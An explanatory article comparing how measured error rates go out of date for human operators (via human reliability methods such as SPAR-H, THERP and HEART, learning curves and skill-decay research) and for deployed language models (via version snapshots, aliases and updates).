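# Experience, training and version updates: how error rates change in human operators and in deployed AI models

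## Error rates, operators and model versions

An error rate is the share of attempts at a task that end in failure. Engineers have estimated error rates for people since the 1950s, when analysts at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. That work grew into the field of human reliability analysis (HRA). Organisations that use a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, for repeated work now need to know its error rate too. But workforces and models change in different ways, so their measured error rates also go out of date in different ways.

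### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is part of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a plant could come to harm, including equipment failures and human errors, and calculate how likely each one is. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cite a 1985 estimate that human error contributes 50 to 70 per cent of the risk at nuclear power plants. The figure is old, but it explains why the nuclear industry took up the subject so early. An analyst identifies where people could go wrong, adds those errors to the model of the plant, and estimates the probability of each. Under the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the results should represent expected operator performance well enough to support decisions about risk,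 though a deliberately pessimistic figure is sometimes acceptable.

The human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task under stated conditions. An HEP of 0.01 means analysts expect about one failure in a hundred attempts. Kelly and Boring put the HEP for ordinary performance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Exceptionally good performance may reach 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 100,000, while poor performance ranges from 1 in 10 to failure every time. They add that people are much less reliable than typical hardware, and that regulators who press for lower HEPs are asking for something unrealistic.

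An example from the same course shows how analysts use these numbers. Operators must isolate a reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. They fail if they do not restore signal power (HEP 0.01), do not restore control power (0.01), or leave both of two valves open (0.01 for the first valve and 0.5 for the second). The probability of leaving both open is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the whole task has an HEP of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025, or one failure in forty attempts. Adding the terms overstates the total by a negligible amount. An outdated input can cause a larger error. If the operators' true chance of failing to restore signal power has risen to 0.05, the total is 0.065, and any calculation that still uses 0.025 understates the task's HEP by a factor of 2.6.

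Conditions enter the estimate through performance shaping factors (PSFs). A PSF is a condition, such as training, stress or the time available, whose rating multiplies a base HEP up or down. Boring and Blackman describe the arithmetic for SPAR-H, a method that American nuclear analysts use widely: the analyst takes a predefined error rate for the type of task and applies the multipliers to it. With a base of 0.01 and one PSF rated at 10, the sum is

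0.01 × 10 = 0.1

so a task that ordinarily fails once in a hundred attempts now fails once in ten. SPAR-H has eight PSFs, and the operator's experience and training together make up one of them. Its base value for simple actions, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, is 0.001. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to rate a PSF only when they have enough information to judge it and when it really drives performance in the case at hand. Otherwise they should leave it at its ordinary level, which changes nothing.

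Even a new HEP is a rough estimate. Analysts often give a middle value and an error factor, then multiply and divide the value by that factor to get the upper and lower bounds. An HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 ranges from 0.0002 to 0.005, so the upper bound is 25 times the lower.

### Weights, versions and the names that point to them

A language model's responses depend mainly on its weights, which are numbers the developer sets by training the model on very large amounts of text. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so a model that has processed a million insurance claims is no better at reading claims than it was on its first day. The developer could use those claims to train a better successor. The model's built-in knowledge also stays fixed after training. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 16 February 2026 as that model's knowledge cutoff. Developers could first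 use the model through OpenAI's programming interface on 9 July, so its knowledge was nearly five months old at release.

A version is one fixed set of weights released under an identifier, and a version update replaces it with another. A snapshot is an identifier meant to point to one version permanently. An alias is an identifier that the provider can redirect to a newer version, so a customer's software can keep calling the same alias and get a different model.

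Snapshots, which stay fixed, are easy to confuse with aliases, which can be redirected to newer snapshots. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights behind an existing Claude model ID, and a changed model gets a new ID. The ID claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The ID claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format as that alias but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with that generation. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that these undated IDs are redirected to newer versions. In 2025 it also offered aliases ending in "-latest", which it typically redirected within a week of a new release, and it advised customers to name a specific version in production.

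OpenAI's model names need the same care. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, gpt-5.6 is an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol. The name chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed which model that was on 24 June and again on 6 August 2026. OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, but it behaves like an alias because the model it points to changes. A firm that tested chat-latest in July and relied on it through the autumn was relying on a model it had not tested, even if it had not changed its own code.

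Pinning a system to a snapshot usually only delays the change, because providers withdraw old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records, for instance, that on 2 June 2026 the company told developers it would remove several image models on 1 December and named a replacement. Pinning lets a customer choose the update date, within limits, and leaves time to test first.

The weights are also only one part of a deployed system. Its output also depends on the operator's instructions, the tools the model can call, the documents it retrieves, any memory of earlier sessions and the software that serves it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, can search the web, search files, run code and operate a computer if the customer switches those tools on. Anthropic says that the component that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule for choosing each next piece of text) can change while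 the weights stay the same, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

### What a measured error rate describes

Suppose a company uses a language model to read maintenance reports and flag those that need attention the same day. A failure is an urgent report that the model does not flag, or a routine one that it does flag, which sends an engineer out unnecessarily. The company tries the system on 1,000 reports and counts 3 failures, an error rate of 0.3 per cent. That rate applies to this version of the model in this deployed system, working on those reports, with reports of that length and those instructions. An HEP is likewise defined for a person or crew, a defined task and stated conditions.

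For software, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd): the chance that a system fails on one task drawn at random from its operational profile. The operational profile is the mix of tasks that the system meets in real use, with their frequencies. If the profile contains several types of task, and type *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the work and fails with probability *f<sub>i</sub>*, then

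pfd = *p*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>n</sub>f<sub>n</sub>*

Suppose nine-tenths of the reports are typed and one-tenth are scans of handwriting, and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 typed reports and 2 in 100 handwritten ones. The pfd is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, which agrees with the 3 failures in the trial. If the company takes over a depot where the engineers still write by hand, and the handwritten share rises to three-tenths, the pfd becomes 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067, more than double the earlier figure, although the model has not changed.

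A measured error rate can go out of date when the tasks change or when the conditions do, as when someone shortens a model's instructions to save money, or a control room crew works the same procedure at four in the morning with half the usual staff. It also goes out of date when the performer changes. The new performer may fail exactly as often as the old one did, but the old count does not measure the new performer, so anyone who wants to keep using the number needs some further reason to believe it.

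### Gradual change and sudden replacement

Operators and models differ most in how they change over time. Operators change gradually and one by one. One is in her first months and improving, another has not practised a rare emergency since last year's training, and a third retires. Kelly and Boring point out that people do not follow the life cycle of equipment, with its early failures, long steady middle and final wearing out. People's reliability rises and falls within a single day as they warm up and later tire. A model with fixed weights neither tires nor learns on the job. Its weights stay the same until an update replaces them all at once.

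In an invented example, fifty operators share 10,000 reports a month equally, and each misjudges 1 in 100. If a novice who misjudges 5 in 100 replaces one of them, the average error rate rises from 0.01 to 0.0108, and the month's errors rise from 100 to 108. If a model has been doing the same work at an error rate of 0.01 and its replacement runs at 0.05, errors rise from 100 to 500 in the first month, because every copy changes on the same day and no experienced colleagues remain to hold the average down. An update can also cut errors from 100 to 20 just as suddenly, and developers usually release a new version because they think it is better. Something similar can happen to people when a plant gives all its crews the same faulty procedure, but in that case the conditions have changed and the operators still have their skills.

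The two numbers also average over different things. Analysts rarely know who will be on shift when an accident happens, so an HEP usually describes a typical crew. Whaley and colleagues, for example, ask analysts to judge the time needed for a diagnosis by how the average operator would perform. Joe and Boring (2014), in *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, found that most methods represent an average operator or crew and treat differences between crews as chance. They think this is a mistake. In an international comparison of HRA methods, crews with the same training and procedures chose different actions in the same simulated emergency, even with the same instrument readings, and they differed more when the scenario was complex. Joe and Boring argue that some of this variation has causes that analysts could identify, such as cognitive ability or the way a crew communicates.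 An HEP of 0.01 could describe a plant where every crew fails in 1% of attempts, or one where half the crews fail in 0.2% and the other half in 1.8%.

A model's error rate does not average over performers of differing skill, because every copy of a version has the same weights. Two sites that run the same version can still get different results because of their tasks, the systems they have built around the model, or chance. The shared weights make evidence easier to gather. If fifty sites run one version in similar systems on similar work, their records can be combined into one long record of a single performer, whereas combining the records of fifty crews gives an estimate of an average that may not fit any of them. However, the copies also share weaknesses. If the weights lead a model to misread a certain abbreviation as harmless, it will tend to do so at all fifty sites, and a second copy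 checking the first may well miss the mistake, which a second crew might have caught.

An error rate averaged over crews also remains reasonably reliable when staff change, as long as recruitment and training stay much the same. Even a long record for one set of model weights gives no such assurance about the weights that replace them. People who rely on either kind of error rate therefore need to know how it becomes outdated, both for operators, whose skill builds up and fades, and for a model that stays the same until it is replaced. They also need to know what testing a new version should undergo before it takes over the old one's work.

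## How human reliability methods credit training and experience

Emergencies are rare, so analysts seldom have a recent count of a crew's failures at an emergency task. Most human reliability methods therefore adjust a base human error probability for the crew's training and experience, which lets an analyst update an estimate when the people doing the work change. But the methods differ on how large the adjustment should be.

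### The SPAR-H calculation

SPAR-H divides a task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting a confusing set of instruments to simply deciding to act, and has a base HEP of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision and has a base HEP of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to count both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because people seldom act without some thought.

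The analyst then rates the crew's experience and training. The multipliers come from the worksheets that NRC risk analysts fill in for each task, which are in NUREG/CR-6883, the 2005 SPAR-H manual. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the multipliers and traces their sources.

| Level | Meaning | Diagnosis multiplier | Action multiplier |
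|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than six months of relevant experience or training | 10 | 3 |
| Nominal | More than six months | 1 | 1 |
| High | Extensive experience, a "demonstrated master" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a cooling pump stops. The crew must work out from the alarms and gauges which pump has failed, then start the standby pump from the control room. Every other condition is ordinary. The HEP for the whole task is the diagnosis part plus the action part:

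- Low: 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.103
- Nominal: 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.011
- High: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0055

The novice crew fails about once in 10 attempts, the nominal crew once in 91 and the highly experienced crew once in 182. (Boring and Blackman's table gives 0.05 for the last crew's diagnosis, which must be a misprint, since the multiplier beside it is 0.5.) Inexperience multiplies the nominal crew's HEP by more than nine, while high experience halves it. Almost all of the novices' extra risk comes from diagnosis. Raising their action multiplier from 3 to 10 would increase their total HEP only from 0.103 to 0.11.

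### Rating a real crew

Whaley and colleagues say that the six-month line is not a firm rule. They point out that an operator who has trained well on an activity for five months may be better qualified than one who has trained on it only occasionally over several years. If analysts applied the line literally, a crew's HEP would drop from 0.103 to 0.011 at six months, although people learn gradually.

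Analysts using human reliability methods should look beyond length of service when they rate a crew's training and experience. The rating should reflect whether the crew has trained on the type of accident being analyzed, how recently and how often, and whether its members have met a similar situation in training or on the job. Analysts can justify a low rating if the training leaves out the scenario or the simulator responds differently from the plant, and skills the crew seldom practices can also lower the rating. The guidance gives examples of subjects where training might be deficient, including how to bypass automatic safety functions and how to spot early signs of trouble while the plant appears to be running normally.

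Analysts consider experience and training together, so good training can offset limited experience, and long experience can offset gaps in training. The rating therefore depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. If a crew has twenty years in the control room but has never been trained on a particular pump failure, one analyst might rate it nominal for its experience and another might rate it low for the gap in its training. Their HEPs for the pump task would differ by a factor of more than nine.

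The rating can also go out of date. If the plant cancels the crew's yearly pump-failure drill for two years, an analyst who knows about the cancellation may change the rating from nominal to low, which raises the HEP from 0.011 to 0.103. An analyst who doesn't know will leave the HEP at 0.011. Analysts also rate a factor as nominal when they lack information, so a crew whose training was checked and found ordinary gets the same HEP as a crew nobody has information about.

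Training also affects the HEP through other factors, such as complexity, which in SPAR-H has a multiplier of 0.1 for an obvious diagnosis. Analysts can apply this multiplier only to a single, simple event that has clear indications and that the operators have experienced before, at least in training. If the pump failure meets those conditions, the HEP falls to 0.001 for diagnosis and 0.002 for the whole task, compared with 0.0055 for the highly experienced crew in the earlier example. In this case, practising the right scenario lowers the estimate more than general mastery does.

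A gap in training can also raise the HEP in several ways. An unprepared crew may find the task more complex, and Whaley and colleagues reserve the higher stress ratings for situations outside what operators have experienced or trained for. They warn analysts against counting the same weakness twice. If an analyst rated the novices low on experience and training, and also applied the multiplier of 2 for high stress only because they were novices, the HEP would double from 0.103 to 0.206.

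### THERP

SPAR-H took much of its data from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) published a draft of the THERP handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version followed in 1983. The draft has separate chapters on stress and skill level, but one table combines the two, with different values for experienced people and novices at each stress level.

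The table below gives the main values in the final version, as Boring and Blackman report them. The multipliers apply to the HEP for the task at ordinary stress. For diagnosis under extreme stress, the table gives an HEP instead of a multiplier.

| Stress and type of task | Skilled | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum stress, step-by-step task | ×1 | ×1 |
| Moderately high stress, step-by-step task | ×2 | ×4 |
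| Moderately high stress, dynamic task | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high stress, step-by-step task | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high stress, diagnosis | HEP 0.25 | HEP 0.50 |

In a task with a fixed sequence of steps, a novice is as reliable as a skilled operator under optimum stress but twice as likely to fail under higher stress. SPAR-H, by contrast, applies the same penalty for inexperience at every level of stress.

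The difference is largest for diagnosis under extreme stress. SPAR-H multiplies the HEP by 5 for this level of stress, so a novice crew's HEP is 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5, the same as in THERP. A nominal crew's HEP is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, one-fifth of THERP's 0.25 for skilled operators. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that THERP is more conservative here. They justify the lower SPAR-H figure by citing the wide variation in how people perform under extreme stress and the shortage of data, since researchers cannot easily or ethically put people through it.

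### HEART and the cost of old habits

J. C. Williams published the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1988. An analyst using it chooses the closest match from a short list of general task types, each with its own error rate, then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what share of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates

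multiplier = (maximum − 1) × share + 1

Operator inexperience has a maximum multiplier of 3. If the analyst judges that half of it applies, the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The analyst can therefore lower the multiplier gradually as a new operator learns, whereas a SPAR-H analyst has to move the crew from one level to the next.

Unlike the SPAR-H scale, HEART also has a condition for operators who may have to unlearn a technique and use one that works on the opposite principle, with a maximum multiplier of 6. For example, if a plant replaces a control panel and operators must now turn a switch right instead of left to open a valve, an operator with twenty years on the old panel may be more likely to get this wrong than a newcomer. An analyst using SPAR-H could account for the problem by rating the training low or the control panel poor, but the veteran would still get the better rating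 for experience.

### IDHEAS

The NRC developed a newer method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA), because analysts had begun to use HRA in situations that older methods did not cover. It applies to ordinary accidents at a running reactor as well as external events, shutdown periods and the use of portable emergency equipment.

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, compiles the human error data behind the method. It is a draft research document, which the NRC distinguishes from regulatory guidance. It sorts the data into 27 tables. Three give base HEPs for scenario familiarity, the completeness and reliability of information, and task complexity. Another seventeen give weights for other conditions, and one of these covers only training and experience.

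Whaley and colleagues have SPAR-H analysts consider whether the crew has been in a similar situation before as part of rating its experience and training. IDHEAS-DATA treats these separately. An unfamiliar scenario affects the base HEP, while weak training raises the HEP through a weight. An analyst can therefore represent a well-trained crew facing something new without describing its training as poor. Another IDHEAS-DATA table covers the combined effects of several conditions, which matters for SPAR-H because its arithmetic assumes a simple way of combining them.

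### Where the SPAR-H multipliers came from

In the first version of SPAR-H, which dates from 1995, analysts rated experience and training separately. Boring and Blackman list the four multipliers, which were the same for diagnosis and action:

| | Poor training | Good training |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience | 10 | 1 |
| High experience | 5 | 0.5 |

In the 1995 scheme, poor training multiplied the HEP by ten whether or not the crew was experienced, while low experience only doubled it, whatever the quality of the training. Training therefore had five times the effect of experience. The 2005 version has only three levels, so analysts can no longer represent the two effects separately. Even so, Whaley and colleagues' advice that good training can offset little experience agrees with the 1995 multiplier of 1 for an inexperienced but well-trained crew.

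Boring and Blackman trace the multipliers of 10 and 5 to THERP's values for novices and skilled operators in a dynamic task under moderately high stress. But THERP's 5 is the effect of stress on people who are already skilled, and its 10 combines that effect with a doubling for inexperience. The 1995 developers used 5 for experienced people with poor training and 10 for inexperienced people with poor training. SPAR-H also has a separate multiplier for stress, so an analyst who gives a crew a low rating for experience and training and a high one for stress appears to count some of the stress twice.

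The 0.5 multiplier for experienced, well-trained crews has a similar problem. Boring and Blackman explain it by noting that skilled workers in THERP have half the HEP of novices. But SPAR-H applies the multiplier to the HEP of an ordinary crew, which already has more than six months of experience, so it treats a difference between novices and skilled workers as a difference between ordinary crews and the best ones.

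For the 2005 version, Boring and Blackman compare the low rating with a different set of THERP entries, in which novices' HEPs are twice those of skilled people for both diagnosis and action. The SPAR-H multipliers are 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. If an analyst used 2 for both parts of the pump task, the novice crew's HEP would be 0.022. The SPAR-H worksheet gives 0.103, which is between four and five times as high.

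The developers used expert judgement to match each level to a THERP entry, and expected to revise the matches as they gained experience with the method. The cut in the action multiplier from 10 to 3 was also based on expert judgement. It was part of a revision meant to reduce overly pessimistic values and raise effects that the earlier version had undercounted. These choices may be sensible, but an analyst has little reason to treat 10 as a measured quantity.

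The base HEPs have a firmer connection to published estimates. The 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's middle estimate for control room operators who have 30 minutes to diagnose a problem. The 0.001 for action matches the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimate for operating the wrong switch, and several THERP estimates for simple slips such as misreading a digital display. Even these estimates are partly judgements. For THERP, Swain and Guttmann drew on expert opinion as well as data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, the military and laboratory experiments. They thought their figures adequate for comparing designs within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". They labelled their graph of how practice maintains emergency skills "hypothetical".

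Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may not multiply as the method assumes, or act independently of one another. For example, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis HEP by 10 when a crew has barely enough time, and by another 10 when the crew is a novice one. The resulting HEP is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, which means certain failure, although some of these crews would surely succeed. Boring and Blackman say the method does not guarantee valid HEPs, and repeat the NRC's advice to check results against the plant's history, other analyses and the views of experts who understand the task.

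### Testing the size of the effect

A direct test would compare novices, ordinary crews and highly experienced crews at the same task under the same conditions, and count failures. The difficulty is the number of attempts. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one SPAR-H analysts assume, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A standard sample-size calculation gives these approximate figures:

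| Comparison | HEPs | Attempts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, low and nominal | 0.1 and 0.01 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, nominal and high | 0.01 and 0.005 | 4,700 |
| Action, low and nominal | 0.003 and 0.001 | 7,800 |
| Action, nominal and high | 0.001 and 0.0005 | 47,000 |

Researchers could plausibly test only the first comparison on a control room simulator. They would need about 100 novice crews, or fewer crews repeating the exercise, though crews would learn from the repetition. Confirming the extra credit for highly experienced crews would take thousands of attempts. The 0.5 multiplier is therefore likely to remain a judgement, which matters less in practice because it can only halve the estimate.

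Simulators have been more useful for testing whole methods. *HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) compared the predictions of several HRA methods with the performance of operating crews on a simulator at a US nuclear plant. Two of the nine teams of analysts used SPAR-H. Such a comparison can expose a method that predicts poorly, but it is a weak test of the experience multiplier by itself. If a SPAR-H team's HEP were too high, the cause could be the base rate, any of the eight factors, the way the factors combine or the team's ratings. Operating crews have also all completed their training, so comparing them gives little information about how an untrained crew would perform.

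Xing and colleagues instead combine existing data from nuclear operations and simulators with data from other industries and published experiments, where researchers can study far more attempts than a control room allows. However, the tasks in those other sources may have little in common with handling a reactor emergency. The collection also includes expert judgement, so even this newer method does not depend on measurements alone. The effort is still worthwhile because, they say, many conventional methods lacked a strong data basis, and the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of the NRC's decisions.

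The direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size. All the methods with published multipliers treat inexperience as a source of error in at least some conditions, but the multiplier for a novice can be 1, 2, 3 or 10, depending on the method, the task and the stress. An analyst whose decision would change within that range should calculate the HEP with more than one multiplier.

### Calculating the factor automatically

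Analysts can also agree on the multipliers but disagree about a rating. In *Dynamicizing SPAR-H*, Boring, Mortenson and colleagues (2023) propose having a computer calculate the experience and training factor. Their work belongs to dynamic HRA, in which a program simulates an accident and updates the error probabilities as it develops. Entering multipliers by hand makes little sense in a simulation that otherwise runs by itself.

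Earlier work in the same project showed that a program could calculate some factors, such as complexity, from the state of the simulated plant. Others, such as stress and fitness for duty, generally also needed a model of the operator, because temperatures and pressures alone are not enough to determine how tired or anxious a person is. The 2023 paper adds data to support a calculation for experience and training.

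The advantages of automatic calculation, according to Boring and colleagues, are that it removes the analyst's subjectivity and makes the analysis repeatable. In the earlier example of the veteran crew with a gap in its training, two analysts could no longer get HEPs nine times apart from the same facts. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and if the program converts training records into the existing SPAR-H multipliers, it will reproduce their weaknesses every time. Someone also has to choose the formula, so some of the judgement moves from the person rating each crew to the person who writes the program. Two crews with identical records would receive the same factor, although Joe and Boring found that crews with the same training can behave quite differently.

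The same paper looks at how experience affects the time a task takes, as well as errors. The effect on time could change the HEP a great deal. Suppose the pump task allows 30 minutes and an ordinary crew needs 20. A less experienced crew that needs all 30 has barely enough time, and in SPAR-H that alone multiplies the diagnosis HEP by 10. Its inexperience may then raise the HEP twice, through the experience rating and through the time rating. A simulation that models the crew's speed directly could treat the delay as a consequence of inexperience, though its designers would still need to avoid counting the inexperience twice.

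An automatic factor could also update the HEP between formal reviews, raising it as the months pass since a crew's last drill and lowering it after the next one. The program would need accurate training records and a reliable estimate of how quickly people forget.

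## How operators gain, lose and renew skill

To keep a crew's error probability up to date, an analyst needs to know how quickly people learn a task and how quickly they lose the skill. Psychologists have studied both since the early twentieth century. They have useful averages, but the rates vary widely between tasks, and psychologists still disagree about the shape of the learning and forgetting curves. Despite this uncertainty, American nuclear regulators set how often a reactor operator must work a shift, practise emergencies and pass an examination.

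### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how performance changes with practice. In most tasks people improve a lot at first and then by smaller and smaller amounts. Psychologists have mainly argued over two formulas for this. If *E*(*N*) is the chance of an error after *N* practice sessions, the formulas are

exponential: *E*(*N*) = *A* + *B* × e<sup>−*αN*</sup>

power: *E*(*N*) = *A* + *B* × (*N* + 1)<sup>−*β*</sup>

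*A* is the error rate that remains however much someone practises. *B* is the part that practice can remove, so a complete beginner fails with probability *A* + *B*. The constants *α* and *β* set the speed of learning. The same formulas describe the time a task takes. Under the exponential formula, each session removes the same fraction of what practice can still remove, while under the power formula that fraction shrinks with each session.

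Suppose a trainee misdiagnoses a failed pump in 1 attempt in 10 at first, and could get down to 1 in 100 with unlimited practice. Then *A* is 0.01 and *B* is 0.09. If *α* is 0.1, the exponential formula gives an error rate after ten sessions of

0.01 + 0.09 × e<sup>−1</sup> = 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.368 = 0.043

A power curve with *β* = 0.417 reaches the same value at ten sessions, but the two curves differ before and after that point.

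| Practice sessions | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.027 |

The power curve falls faster at the start and then flattens, which matches the general description of the two curves in NUPsychNews (2018), a psychology news blog at the University of Newcastle. A training manager could hardly tell the curves apart by counting errors in the first ten sessions, since it takes thousands of attempts to distinguish a rate of 0.091 from one of 0.077. Yet the forecasts for session fifty differ by a factor of about two and a half, and a manager who assumed the power curve would expect the trainee to need supervision for much longer.

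### Averages and individuals

According to *Refining the Law of Practice*, by Evans, Brown and colleagues, early researchers favoured the power formula because they averaged the results of many participants. The averages followed a power curve even though an exponential curve described each person better.

For example, one trainee might lose half of her remaining avoidable errors in every session, while another loses a tenth of his. Both are improving exponentially. After one session they have, on average, 70 per cent of their avoidable errors left, a drop of 30 per cent. Between the tenth session and the eleventh, the average drops by only 10 per cent, because the fast learner has almost no avoidable errors left and the slow learner now accounts for nearly all of them. The average seems to show learning that slows down, as in a power curve, even though each trainee still loses the same proportion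 of errors in every session.

The right curve therefore depends on the question. An HEP usually describes an average crew, so a curve fitted to averages may be good enough for a whole intake of trainees. A supervisor deciding whether one trainee can work alone needs that trainee's own curve, because the group average could make the trainee look more or less ready than they are.

Evans and colleagues also object that both formulas assume improvement slows steadily from the first session. There are sometimes clear exceptions, such as a learner who makes little progress for a while and then improves quickly. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, they used a method of comparing formulas that accounts for the ability of a more flexible formula to fit almost any data. The results supported a delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start before the exponential improvement, in a clear majority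 of the types of experiment.

These experiments measured response times, while an HEP measures how often people fail. People can work faster by accepting more mistakes, so response times can fall without error rates falling. The practice laws also predict performance from the number of attempts at a task, while SPAR-H's experience levels are based mainly on months. An operator who has handled a simulated pump failure once a year for twenty years has had as many practice sessions as a trainee who handled twenty in her first year. The exponential curve above would give both an error rate of 0.022, assuming the operator forgot nothing between sessions.

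### Forgetting

Skill decay is the loss of performance after a period without practice. To combine studies that score performance differently, psychologists convert each result to an effect size, *d*, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A negative *d* means that performance got worse.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 data points from 53 articles. Skill loss was almost zero immediately after training (*d* = −0.01) but large after more than a year without use (*d* = −1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after more than a year without use would score lower than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. People retained skill better on physical tasks, natural tasks and tasks scored on speed than on cognitive tasks,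 artificial tasks and tasks scored on accuracy.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the most recent large meta-analysis, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats the time between training and testing as a continuous quantity, so it gives a rate of skill loss per month. Earlier reviews did not do this, and they relied on fewer studies, most with short gaps between training and testing.

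| How the study scored performance | Loss per month, in standard deviations | Months until half the training gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | 6.5 |
| Speed | 0.06 | 13 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.06 | 11 |

Accuracy is the measure closest to an error rate, and people lose it about twice as fast as they lose speed. Someone who has not practised for seven months may still look fluent while making many more mistakes. For example, if training cut a trainee's error rate from 0.10 to 0.02, losing half that gain would raise it to 0.06, three times the rate at the end of training. This is only a rough guide, because the meta-analysis measures gains in standard deviations, which do not convert directly into failure probabilities.

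The monthly rates add up to a loss of about 1 standard deviation in accuracy after a year, less than the 1.4 that Arthur and colleagues found. The choice of tasks may be one reason. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the 2025 work, counted only learned actions that involve movement, which excluded reciting the steps of a procedure. Starting a standby pump from a control panel qualifies, but most of the risk in the SPAR-H pump example comes from diagnosis, which is mainly thinking. Since Arthur and colleagues found that skill at cognitive tasks fades faster, the newer monthly figures could understate how quickly a crew loses the ability to diagnose a rare fault.

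Skill also cannot keep declining at a constant monthly rate forever. Tatel estimates that people lose all of their initial gain within one to two and a half years of training. If the decline continued at the same rate after that, trained people would become worse than people who had never trained, which is hard to believe for most tasks.

### Individual studies and different tasks

*The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* reports a trial in which two groups trained in keyhole suturing and one, chosen at random, kept practising. Training cut the other group's median errors on the suturing task from 6.0 to 1.3, but after six months without practice it made 3.8, losing 53 per cent of its improvement. Its median time fell from 611 seconds to 196 with training, then rose to 309, a loss of 27 per cent of its gain in speed. The monthly rates in the meta-analysis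 would predict losses of roughly 46 and 23 per cent respectively. The group that kept practising was still at 1.3 errors after six months and had become slightly faster.

The agreement is encouraging, but individuals in the trial varied widely, and other studies have found slower loss. After a year, the novices in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* had kept an estimated 68 per cent of their error reduction and 76 per cent of their gain in speed. The uncertainty range for the first figure is 25 to 92 per cent, which is compatible with both rapid and very slow forgetting.

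The same novices made a median of 13 more errors than they had just after training, mostly because they dropped more needles and threads. They were no more likely to puncture the practice tube unnecessarily, which is arguably the error that would matter most in a patient. An analyst who used the total number of errors to estimate the human error probability (HEP) for unnecessary punctures would overstate the decay.

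Emergency skills are among the first to decline in medicine. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that airway management and defibrillation skills decline between four and six months after training. Keyhole surgery skills decline after six to eight months, and skills in inserting dialysis catheters last more than a year. Reviewers disagree about the size of the losses. Anaesthetists in one study retained 80 per cent of the airway skills they learned in a simulator, while orthopaedic residents in another completely lost their simulated shoulder-surgery skills after six months without using them.

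*Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* describes a similar conflict. Some studies found that people kept their skills for 14 months, while others found a decline by six months. The results are hard to combine because the samples were small and the study designs differed. Training methods may also explain some of the variation. Trainees forgot less when their courses used deliberate practice (repeated work on specific weaknesses) or mastery learning (training until they reach a set standard).

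Measured skill loss also depends on how people are tested. If researchers average scores over several attempts after a long gap, the result includes some relearning. According to the 2025 meta-analysis, studies need to separate skill loss from relearning. For emergencies, the first attempt is the relevant one, because a crew may not get another.

Researchers have much less evidence on how teams forget than on how individuals do. This gap matters to nuclear analysts because a control room crew also has to remember how to divide the work and pass on information.

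### Long service and recent practice

Working in a job does not preserve every skill the job may require. In the Australian review, health practitioners who were still in practice also lost skills they had not used since training. Tatel cites a study in which physicians' proficiency in certain skills correlated at 0.60 with their exposure to those skills. The correlation does not show which came first, and hospitals may give more procedures to physicians who are already good at them. Even so, the result agrees with the experiments, in which researchers decided who would practise.

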